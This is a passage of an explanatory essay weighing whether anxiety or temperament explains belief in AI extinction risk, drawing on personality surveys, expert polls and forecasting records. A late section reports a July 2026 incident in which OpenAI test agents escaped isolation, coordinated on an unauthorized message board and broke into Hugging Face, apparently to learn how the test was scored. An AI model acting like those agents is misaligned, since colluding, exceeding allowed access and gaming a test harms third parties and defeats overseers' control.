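The surveys were also six years apart, and the community might have become more anxious in that time. The EA Survey team doubted it, because the movement's mix of ages and sexes had barely changed. The 2024 survey counted only effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a cause, so the team also checked whether commitment explained the difference. The roughly 250 people in the 2018 data who volunteered for at least that long scored, if anything, lower on neuroticism than the full sample, though the margins of error overlapped.

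The results may also depend on who chose to answer. One reader of the 2024 results had quit the questionnaire halfway because they found it long and full of compulsory questions that didn't interest them. They guessed that the people who finished were mostly junior and had time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It also listed respondents' employers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

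This is a good answer to the concern about seniority, but not to the one about temperament. People willing to spend 15 minutes describing their personality may differ in temperament from colleagues at the same company who aren't. The 2018 section was also optional, so it has the same weakness.

The 2018 result is better evidence about effective altruists, because its sample was six times larger and its norms were much better. The 2024 result is the only one for alignment researchers, and it is too unreliable to support much.

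### How big is the difference?

A statistically significant difference can still be tiny, so its size matters too. Psychologists often measure size with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. A *d* of 1 is large.

For men aged 21 to 30, the EA Survey team put the difference in neuroticism at 0.388, with a confidence interval from 0.255 to 0.421. The estimate should be at the middle of an interval of this sort, which is 0.338, so 0.388 is probably a typo. For men aged 31 to 40, the estimate was 0.366, which is the middle of its interval, 0.231 to 0.500. The gap in both age groups was therefore a bit over a third of a standard deviation, or roughly half a point on the test's seven-point scale.

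Even the higher figure is modest. If two groups' scores form bell curves of the same width and *d* is 0.39, the curves overlap by about 85%. A randomly chosen man from the effective altruist group would be calmer than a randomly chosen man from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. If the groups are of equal size, group membership accounts for just under 4% of the variation in scores (*d*² / (*d*² + 4) = 0.152 / 4.152), and the rest is variation among people within each group.

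Small differences in averages have larger effects at the extremes. Suppose 5% of men in general score above some high level of neuroticism. If effective altruist men score 0.34 standard deviations lower on average and vary just as much, about 2.4% of them will exceed that level, roughly half the general rate. A shift of the same size in the other direction would roughly double the share of very anxious people. Outsiders tend to remember the very anxious members, so a community could get a reputation for neurosis from a difference that hardly affects its typical member.

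AE Studio's post doesn't give the size of the gap it found, although a reader asked for it. With 125 respondents and a large comparison group, a *d* of about 0.18 would be statistically significant, so the gap might be very small.

To estimate how much such a gap could affect belief in AI risk, suppose alignment researchers really were 0.39 standard deviations *more* neurotic than the public. Suppose also that neuroticism had a correlation of 0.3 with p(doom), which would be fairly strong for a broad trait and a specific opinion. Multiplying the two gives an expected increase of 0.12 standard deviations in the group's average p(doom). If the public's estimates averaged 5% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an equally well-informed group with this extra neuroticism would average about 6%.

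The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes a linear effect. But the inputs would have to be very different to get from 5% to the 20% or more that many advocates give. Neuroticism may well shift people's estimates slightly, and it may matter a lot for a few individuals, but it looks far too weak to explain why the whole community believes what it does.

### Cheerful leaders and misjudged colleagues

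Other results in the 2024 survey fit badly with the picture of a community gripped by dread. About 18% of the alignment sample, some twenty people, said they led or helped to lead an alignment organization. AE Studio measured their general optimism with questions about their outlook on life rather than AI, such as whether they had a "glass-half-full" mentality, and found a pocket of extremely optimistic people among them. The leaders are few, but they have more influence than most on what the field does.

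The survey also asked people for their own views and what they thought their colleagues believed. Most alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they predicted that most of their colleagues did. They also thought that others were less hopeful about making real progress on alignment before then. If researchers overestimate how pessimistic their own field is, outsiders who know it through its most alarming posts probably do too.

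The predictions were about the whole field, but AE Studio could compare them only with the answers of people who filled in the survey. If the gloomiest researchers were too busy or too dispirited to respond, the predictions may still have been correct.

In its discussion, AE Studio says little about the result that is hardest for the distress account to explain. Its two samples differed in agreeableness and conscientiousness, but it reported no difference in neuroticism, even though the effective altruists were on the whole more enthusiastic about global health and animal welfare than about AI risk. If people who fight malaria are about as neurotic as people who fear AI, neuroticism may help explain why someone devotes their life to a grim problem, but not why they chose AI.

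Temperament did predict some opinions within the field. AE Studio fed the alignment researchers' scores on all its psychological scales into a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees from the data and combines their predictions. The program predicted researchers' views on a range of questions significantly better than chance. More than 60% of the sample supported pausing or drastically slowing AI development, and the most useful predictor of this view was how much a person valued liberty as a moral principle. Self-control was the most useful predictor of views on the promise of research on controlling AI.

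Both findings are a little humbling, since researchers presumably think they hold these views for technical reasons. But the findings don't particularly support the distress account, because neither of the leading predictors measured anxiety. The survey also compared dozens of traits with many opinions in only 125 people, so some of the patterns will not appear in another sample.

### Temperament and choice of cause

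The survey team used the 2018 data to test whether effective altruists' personalities were linked to the causes they favoured. They scored each person on how far they favoured reducing risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other threats to humanity's future over reducing global poverty and improving mental health, and took age and sex into account.

All the links were weak. The clearest was that people who did less perspective taking, or imagining themselves in another person's place, were slightly more likely to prioritise threats to humanity's future. That suggests some detachment, which is almost the opposite of what Valentine described. But the team's index combined AI with other threats, so it can't isolate people who fear AI in particular. Everyone in the sample had also already joined the movement. If joining requires a certain temperament, a survey of members will understate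 how much that temperament matters.

A member of the movement later reanalyzed the same data by comparing people who called a cause their top priority with people who thought it deserved no money. The analyst wrote down three predictions beforehand, including that openness would go with putting AI safety first, but the data supported none of them. The analyst did find lower emotional stability, but among people who put animal welfare first.

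Even that finding is uncertain. The analyst ran 55 comparisons and ten were significant by the usual test, when chance alone would produce two or three. Some of the ten are probably real, but nobody can tell which. The groups were also small. Women in the survey were much keener on some causes than men were, and women and men differ on average in several Big Five traits, so gender may explain some of the personality differences between the groups.

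### An anxious job

How people feel at work can differ from their temperament. In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes. He discussed the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and most respondents were aged 25 to 45.

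Greenberg's team showed respondents a list of psychological difficulties, and the median respondent ticked six. The most common was trouble switching off from work, at 68%, while 54% reported anxiety or worry about their work. 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

These figures are weaker support for the critics than they seem, because distress is also common among other ambitious young people in insecure jobs. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. A review of nine studies covering more than 15,000 PhD students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% and of anxiety in 17%. The questions differed from Greenberg's, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Even so, much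 of the strain in AI safety may come from short contracts, long hours and competition for status, which would wear people down whatever they were working on.

One commenter on the 2018 results compared effective altruists to air traffic controllers, whose work would make anyone anxious but who are probably calmer than average because anxious people avoid the job or fail the screening. If that is right, the 2018 team and Greenberg could both be correct, since calm people can have stressful jobs. It would also match what Anna Salamon heard from people who avoided thinking about AI scenarios in case it upset them too much. The 2018 team thought it just as possible that anxious people join and then leave, but they couldn't tell because they had tested everyone only once.

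Surveys about mental health may mainly attract people with mental health problems. *EA mental health survey results and analysis*, which reported an early survey of effective altruists, found a great many disorders. It concluded that some selection effect must be at work, but that the data couldn't show whether the movement or the survey had attracted such people. Wise, Low and Darnell (2025), in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, relied instead on the general EA Survey of 2022, in which most respondents called the movement's effect on their mental health neutral or good. A general survey avoids attracting mainly the unwell, but as Wise and colleagues acknowledge, people whom the movement made miserable may have left before the survey. The three also wrote for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has an interest in a reassuring answer.

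Greenberg mentioned in passing that he has been a worrier all his life, so his temperament clearly came before any thoughts about superintelligence. That fits the distress account, but hundreds of millions of people are lifelong worriers, and hardly any of them work on AI.

### Fear of AI among the public

Because so few people work on AI risk, psychologists have mostly studied the attitudes of ordinary adults. The study closest to the question is *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. They recruited 402 American adults online in June 2023 and gave them the same ten-item personality test as the EA Survey, along with measures of loneliness, self-esteem and social skill. Half the participants first spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most participants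 disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were more neurotic or lonelier viewed AI's large-scale impact less favourably, while those who were more agreeable, more socially confident or more at home with technology viewed it more favourably.

This is evidence for a modest version of the charge. Among people who mostly know little about the arguments, the anxious seem to be more pessimistic about AI. But the study measured general attitudes to AI, and a person can expect AI to make life worse without expecting it to kill anyone. It also measured temperament and attitudes at the same time, so a third factor could explain both. Losing a job, for example, might make someone lonely, anxious and hostile to automation.

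Other results are less consistent. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* examined attitudes to ChatGPT in two samples and found that more extraverted women were less inclined to see it as a danger to humanity. Earlier research, by contrast, had found introverts more forgiving of AI's faults. A study using another questionnaire found that both positive and negative attitudes to AI were at most weakly related to psychological distress.

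One older finding comes close to Valentine's story about infancy. *Attitudes towards AI*, a study of personality and opinions about the technology, cites research in which people high in attachment anxiety were more negative about AI. Attachment anxiety is a persistent fear of being left or rejected by the people one depends on, and many psychologists trace it partly to early care. The study also lists exposure to dystopian science fiction as a predictor. A follower of Valentine could fairly cite the attachment result, but it concerns dislike of AI in general, and it relies on adults' descriptions of their own attachment, so nobody observed what had happened to them as babies.

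People who worry about one AI problem tend to worry about the others. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking asked 403 American adults how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from low-quality content and lost jobs to superintelligence. Travis M.'s *Study Report* found that every concern was positively correlated with every other, at 0.48 on average, and that a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. An anxious temperament could produce that pattern, but so could a low opinion of technology companies or a habit of giving the same answer to every question. The survey had no personality test, so it can't separate these explanations. Age, sex, income, politics and eight other characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern, and how much people said they knew about AI made no detectable difference.

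Beliefs about the end of the world may matter more than anxiety. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes research led by the psychologist Matthew Billet. His team found that many Americans expect the world to end soon, and that how they imagine it ending affects how they respond to threats such as climate change and AI. This is closer to the religious explanation than to the one about distress. However, the research concerns the general public, whose apocalyptic beliefs are often conventionally religious, rather than people who work on alignment, who are mostly secular.

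Optimism about AI is also linked to personality. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* introduces a scale that measures the tendency to dwell on AI's benefits and neglect its dangers. In an international sample of 543 people, those who felt more in control of their lives tended to score higher.

Research on the most extreme fears has barely begun. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) studied how 159 people felt about machines surpassing humans, and noted that there was little earlier research on such feelings. There seems to be no published personality study of the senior scientists who have warned about extinction, so claims about the temperament of people like Hinton and Bengio rest on impressions.

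### A study that could test the distress account

None of these surveys followed people over time. A proper test would have to, starting with people who don't yet hold the belief.

University students about to take an introductory course on AI risk would be better subjects than applicants to AI safety programmes, who already take the danger seriously. Before the first lecture, researchers would measure each student's neuroticism with a much longer test than the ten-item one, ask a friend to rate the student too, and record the student's mood and p(doom). They would do the same for a comparison group of students, matched for age, sex, field of study and grades, who were about to take a course on another grim subject, such as pandemics. They would then repeat the measurements every few months for several years, including with people who lost interest, and note who went to work in AI safety.

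The comparison group matters because of the 2024 result. If anxious students are drawn to pandemics as much as to AI, their anxiety explains an interest in disasters generally but does little to explain an interest in AI in particular.

The distress account and its main rival make different predictions about such a study:

| What researchers would look at | If distress produces the belief | If the belief produces distress |
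|---|---|---|
| Change in p(doom) after the same lectures | Larger among anxious students | About the same for anxious and calm students |
| Order of events | Mood worsens first | p(doom) rises first |
| Who joins the field | Mostly the more anxious | Temperament matters little, or anxious students stay away |
| Effect of treating anxiety | p(doom) falls too | People feel better and p(doom) stays put |

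The experiment in the last row would be the most convincing evidence, because researchers could randomly choose who gets treatment first and who waits. A similar experiment might be cheap to run. Rethink Wellbeing's *How Are EAs Really Doing?*, an invitation to a 2026 survey, mentions that more than 150 effective altruists have been through the organization's 12-week groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy. If the organizers put a random half of the next 150 people on a waiting list and asked everyone for their p(doom) at the start and end, they could detect an effect of about 0.46 standard deviations or more. That is a fairly large effect, so a null result would not rule out a smaller one.

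The main study would need more people. About 780 students would have to stay to the end for researchers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.1 between neuroticism and a later change in p(doom). If a tenth of those students joined the field, researchers could also detect a difference in temperament of about a third of a standard deviation between those who joined and those who didn't, roughly the size of the gap in the 2018 data.

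Researchers should also publish their predictions and exact analysis before they see any results (preregistration). Otherwise, someone comparing five traits with a dozen opinions will almost certainly find a correlation by chance. Both sides should agree beforehand on how large an effect would count as support. A correlation of 0.1 would be interesting, but it wouldn't justify saying that distress "drives" the belief.

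A questionnaire that asks whether someone is easily upset could miss the people who matter if, as Valentine and Salamon suspect, some people are unaware of their own distress. Preregistration would help here too. Defenders of the distress account would have to say in advance what would reveal hidden distress, such as heart rate during a discussion of AI or a structured interview about childhood, so that they couldn't explain away calm believers afterwards.

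If anxious and calm students heard the same lectures, and the anxious ones then put p(doom) at 20% and the calm ones at 5%, their personality scores still wouldn't show which group was closer to the truth.

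## Who shares the worry, and how its forecasts have fared

If the temperament of one community explains the fear of AI, we would expect people outside that community not to share it. If fear also inflates forecasts, frightened people should keep predicting things that arrive late or not at all. We can check both predictions without studying the believers' minds, by looking at surveys of other people and comparing old forecasts with what happened.

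### What AI researchers say

AI researchers are useful outsiders to ask, because they understand the technology and most have no connection with LessWrong. AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety community, surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports that most respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more.

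AI Impacts tried several wordings because people's answers to questions like these can depend on small details. The extinction estimates were fairly stable, with a median of 5% on three versions of the question and 10% on the fourth. The timelines varied much more. The researchers surveyed gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they put even odds on machines doing every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is largely a set of tasks.

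A 5% estimate from someone new to the question is therefore a rough expression of concern, and AI Impacts itself advises against treating the numbers as reliable forecasts. The survey is still good evidence that many researchers with no social ties to rationalists think the danger is worth taking seriously.

Newer evidence supports this. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. But they might favour this because they worry about unemployment or cyberattacks, so the result can't be converted into a p(doom).

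In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow it down. These people had financial reasons to stay calm, so their concern counts for more than a campaigner's would. But the statement doesn't mention extinction, and some employees of these companies came to AI through the rationalist community.

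The public is worried too. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll in which 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

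But public opinion is a poor test of whether outsiders reach the belief independently. The September poll appeared within days of Coxon's post, and most Americans who now worry about extinction presumably heard about the risk from someone who was already worried. In the study by Guingrich and Graziano three years earlier, most participants said they did not worry about AI taking over. The questions were different, but the public seems to have learned this fear recently.

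### Who fills in the questionnaire

Surveys can greatly overstate concern when worried people are more willing to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. Before a Harvard event about AI and extinction, the organizers asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the original version, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

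Much of the difference between the surveys probably comes from who attended, since people who spend an evening hearing about human extinction are unlikely to be typical of any wider group. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and the organizers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of asking for a number.

The AI Impacts survey could have a milder version of the same problem, since about 85% of the researchers it contacted didn't take part. Suppose that 55% of those who replied put the risk at 5% or more, and that people with this view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. The median among all the researchers invited would then fall below 5%, but about 38% of them would still be worried.

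AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives reasons to think the distortion was smaller than that. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts offered respondents payment, which helps recruit people who don't care about the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left because extinction came up.

The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction. Only about a tenth of respondents called the subject a particular interest, too few to produce the result even if all of them were committed advocates.

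Some selection effects work in the opposite direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. Beliefs about AI can also affect who enters the field. A student who thinks AI will cure cancer has more reason to become an AI researcher than one who thinks it may kill everyone, so even a survey that every researcher answered would miss anyone whose worry kept them out.

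The psychology of the rationalist community can't fully explain concern about AI, because thousands of people outside the community are concerned too. It could still help explain why advocates often put the risk at 20% or more when the typical researcher puts it at 5%. Critics would do better to ask why that gap exists than why anyone worries at all.

### What separates the worried from the unworried

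To find the source of such gaps, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, about a tenth of those he contacted, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people will always be able to switch off, and thought catastrophic risks were overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

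Most of the sample (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. People can easily endorse a general call for concern without being very concerned themselves, so the 77% figure does not by itself show a consensus.

Field also tested how well people knew the ideas behind the worry. One was instrumental convergence, the principle that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, which Russell's coffee-fetching robot illustrates. About 63% had never heard the term or didn't know what it meant. People who knew it better were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was –0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

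Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. That may be right, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety. Yudkowsky coined another of Field's test terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", so knowing it may be a better sign of having spent time on LessWrong than of understanding the danger. A sceptic could also point out that the safety researchers knew less than their colleagues about some ordinary machine learning concepts, and argue that safety researchers worry because they don't know enough engineering.

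Within the survey, Field randomly gave each person one of four short readings: a summary of the problem by Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions barely changed, and he found no significant difference between the readings. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for scepticism, reading one should have had more effect. People found Russell's summary the most convincing, whereas Aschenbrenner's scenario should have stood out if frightening stories were especially persuasive.

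The experiment could have detected only a large effect, because only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per reading. Five minutes is also a short time to change someone's mind about the future of humanity. The comparison between professions is weaker still, because Field's percentages and averages imply that only seven or eight safety researchers took part, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded his work.

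### Two months of argument

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, found that specialists were far more worried about extinction than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them try to work out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes the full report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk".

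The worried participants were all specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

Both groups gave odds of around 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in almost all economically important thinking, so doubts about AI's abilities don't explain why the sceptics were less worried. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, compared with 40% from the worried group.

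The groups differed mainly over what would happen this century once powerful AI existed. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and wanted strong evidence before accepting an extraordinary claim about extinction. The worried participants thought building something more capable than people was dangerous by default, and that others should have to show it was safe. This resembles the division Field found between people who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent.

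The Institute also asked participants for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the answer to one of the strongest questions would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point, so they could still disagree almost as much in 2030.

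Motivated reasoning might explain why the participants' views changed little in two months, but the lack of change doesn't show which side was guilty of it. Two people can also reason well from different starting assumptions and still disagree widely if the evidence that would settle their disagreement isn't available yet. The Institute had chosen participants because they disagreed, so they may have been unusually unlikely to change their minds.

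### Did the worried expect too much?

In the discussion under his post, Valentine reasoned that if distress made the community's timelines too short, AI should keep arriving later than its members expected. He thought this would be a slow and noisy way to detect a bias, but several years of results are now available.

In September 2025, the Institute checked the forecasts from its 2022 tournament whose outcomes were already known. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the scores AI systems went on to achieve on several benchmarks. The specialists, who were more worried as a group, were also more accurate, at about 25%, but they too had expected slower progress. Among individuals, though, the Institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of long-term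 risk, so the results didn't favour either camp on extinction.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored a later set of predictions, including his own, which were bolder than most. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concluded that over 18 months, superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too.

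| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
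| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. AI did this less than two years later, 28 years earlier than forecast. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

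Todd had reason to welcome this verdict, because he has encouraged people to work on AI risk for years and argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He also chose which forecasts to include. But the benchmark scores are public, and he records that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Todd found that only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic about the pace of AI progress, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18. Ng might have predicted that people with a product to sell would overestimate the pace, but most other people underestimated it.

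The most famous forecast by worried people, AI 2027, also overshot. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario's measurable predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes 16 months of real time. But some of the scenario's numbers were too low. In it, the leading AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

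"AI 2027" can fairly be criticized for predicting faster progress than has occurred. But its authors presented the scenario as the single most likely course and expected somewhat later dates on average, and Todd still ranks it among the most accurate forecasts he examined. If fear distorted their view of AI's progress, it led to a smaller error than whatever made others expect so little.

### Fast progress and danger

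Being right about what AI can do is different from being right that it will kill people. Suppose an advocate gives an 80% chance that very powerful AI arrives within 20 years, and a 25% chance that it causes extinction if it arrives. Her estimate of extinction is 20%. A sceptic gives 40% and 0.5%, so his estimate is 0.2%. Then powerful AI arrives, which the advocate had thought more likely than the sceptic did. Their estimates of extinction should now be 25% and 0.5%. His has more than doubled, but the difference between them has grown from 19.8 percentage points to 24.5, because they still disagree about what powerful AI will do.

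A good record of predicting AI capabilities should make people listen more carefully to a forecaster's other views, but how much more is uncertain, because skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) makes this point about Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay predicted how AI would develop up to 2026. He foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves, then agents. His technical predictions held up well, but most of his predictions about politics and culture did not.

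A prediction of catastrophe also depends on politics and culture, including whether someone decides to release a dangerous system, whether governments step in, and whether companies copy each other's precautions. People who predicted capabilities by extrapolating trends have no comparable trend for these decisions.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes the same difficulty for AI forecasters. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, and researchers want to know how fast that skill fades on other kinds, such as conditional questions. Nobody will be able to build a track record on one such question, the chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence.

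### When forecasters change their minds

Accuracy is easier to judge when forecasters explain their revisions. In the summer of 2025, Kokotajlo told readers of *Consider chilling out in 2028* that his timelines had lengthened by about a year, and he gave even odds of human-level AI by the end of 2028. A commenter asked what could have changed since "AI 2027" came out in April. Kokotajlo answered that he and his coauthors had finished the draft in December and spent the months before publication editing it.

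The evidence supports that first revision, since AI progressed more slowly in 2025 than the scenario had described. The later grading quantified the difference. But the revision also exposed him to the criticism that the famous date had slipped within months of publication.

In November 2026 the forecasts moved sharply the other way. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Until then, even the author with the shortest timelines had put the chance of such AI arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

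The measured pace of progress explains part of this. In their scenario, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. AI that could replace the best researchers would come between those two milestones, so by this calculation 2027 is possible but early.

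The rest of the move depends mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. If AI helps to build better AI, progress should accelerate, and extending the current pace will give dates that are too late. That is a sound reason to revise a forecast, but outsiders can check a benchmark score much more easily than how much faster a company's researchers are working. The revision also came two months after the largest wave of alarm about AI so far, so a critic could reasonably wonder whether the mood influenced it. Over the next year, readers will be able to judge whether the new dates were better than the old ones.

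The forecasts have at least moved in both directions, and other people in the community describe similar changes in their own. One commenter under Valentine's post had guessed in the mid-2000s that superintelligence would arrive between 2035 and 2045. By 2018 he had largely given up that forecast because he had seen nothing like the systems he expected by then. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, made him nervous again, and a version of GPT-3.5 brought him back to his original dates. This is his own recollection, but someone who needed something to fear would have had little reason to drop the idea for several years.

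### A date for taking stock

Valentine wanted the community to agree on a test in advance. He suggested that if the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same as it had in mid-2025, with disaster still seeming imminent, people should stop and reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, which investors set while they are calm so that a share is sold automatically if it falls to a certain price.

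He acknowledged that if "AI 2027" failed to come true, its supporters could say that its publicity had prevented the disaster, and use the failure as a reason to carry on. He asked readers to say beforehand how they would distinguish a prevented disaster from a forecast that had been wrong all along.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the date was a mistake. He estimated that about 80% of the community's recorded predictions placed the decisive events later, so finding everyone alive in 2028 would tell them little. If AI had not surpassed humans by then, someone who had given a 20% chance to its doing so before 2028 and a 20% chance to its never doing so should raise the chance of never only to 25%. Valentine admitted that he hadn't known how late most of the forecasts were, but he worried that if he was right, waiting another decade would mean a lot of needless suffering.

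Another reader objected that even a long delay would be little evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be when it comes. The most direct test would be to build it, which he compared to pulling the trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded. Others suggested earlier signs to watch for. One proposed 2032 or 2034 as a better date, because companies would probably no longer be able to increase their computing power so quickly by then. Another thought that if companies had not started building much larger training centres by 2027 or 2028, that would already be a reason to expect slower progress.

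A year before the deadline, the world feels different than it did in 2025. Valentine expected things to look steadily more dire whether or not they got worse, so a change in mood alone wouldn't count against his forecast. But the test scores and revenues that Todd collected don't depend on anyone's mood, and they rose faster than most people expected. So at least some of the increase in alarm since 2025 has a cause outside the community.

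One commenter proposed testing Valentine's theory by checking whether people discuss emotionally gripping topics more than useful ones. This is a better test because it doesn't require waiting, but so far the commenter and Valentine have offered only impressions.

A researcher could test these impressions by counting posts and comments. Specialists would rate a few dozen topics, from timelines to technical work on how models reason, by their importance for safety, and a separate group of readers would rate how much hope or dread each topic stirred. The researcher would then count the posts and comments on each topic over several years. If more emotional topics drew more attention even among those of equal importance, that would support Valentine's theory. If importance explained nearly all the differences in attention, that would seriously weaken it.

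The specialists would have to come from outside the community as well as inside it, or their ratings of importance might reflect the same emotions. The researcher would also need comparison groups, since climate scientists and football fans probably talk about exciting topics more than the topics' importance justifies. A clear result would explain only what people pay attention to, and a community could still estimate the risk sensibly even if it spent half its time on the wrong topics.

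### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 made it much harder to claim, as critics often have, that nothing anyone has observed supports the fear of AI escaping human control. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

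According to METR, the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not to harm anyone. A sceptic can also put much of the blame on poor security and a badly designed test. But advocates had long argued that systems pursuing an ordinary goal would get around restrictions if that helped, and many of these agents did so together. An event like this is more likely if that argument is right than if AI is simply a tool that stays within the limits people set.

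The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. Agents that cheat on a test are far less capable than agents that could defeat every attempt to stop them, and nobody has observed anything like the latter. The break-in also doesn't rebut the complaint that advocates would have kept their belief even if the agents had behaved perfectly. But it does give people who have never dreaded AI a concrete reason to worry about controlling it.

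## How the community answers charges of bias in its own ranks

When critics question their motives, many AI risk advocates would rather talk about concrete events, such as the Hugging Face break-in, than about themselves. But rationalists study bias as a hobby, and effective altruists have paid people to criticize their movement, so these groups have discussed the charge of bias more than outsiders might expect.

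### Back to the object level

In the thread under *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one commenter told Valentine that the wider debate already had an "overemphasis on psychological factors" and that people should return to the question of the risk itself. The commenter accepted that some individuals might come to AI safety because an enormous problem gives them an excuse to avoid dull ones. But they doubted that this could explain why the field exists, and did not think it was a reason to question the field's conclusions.

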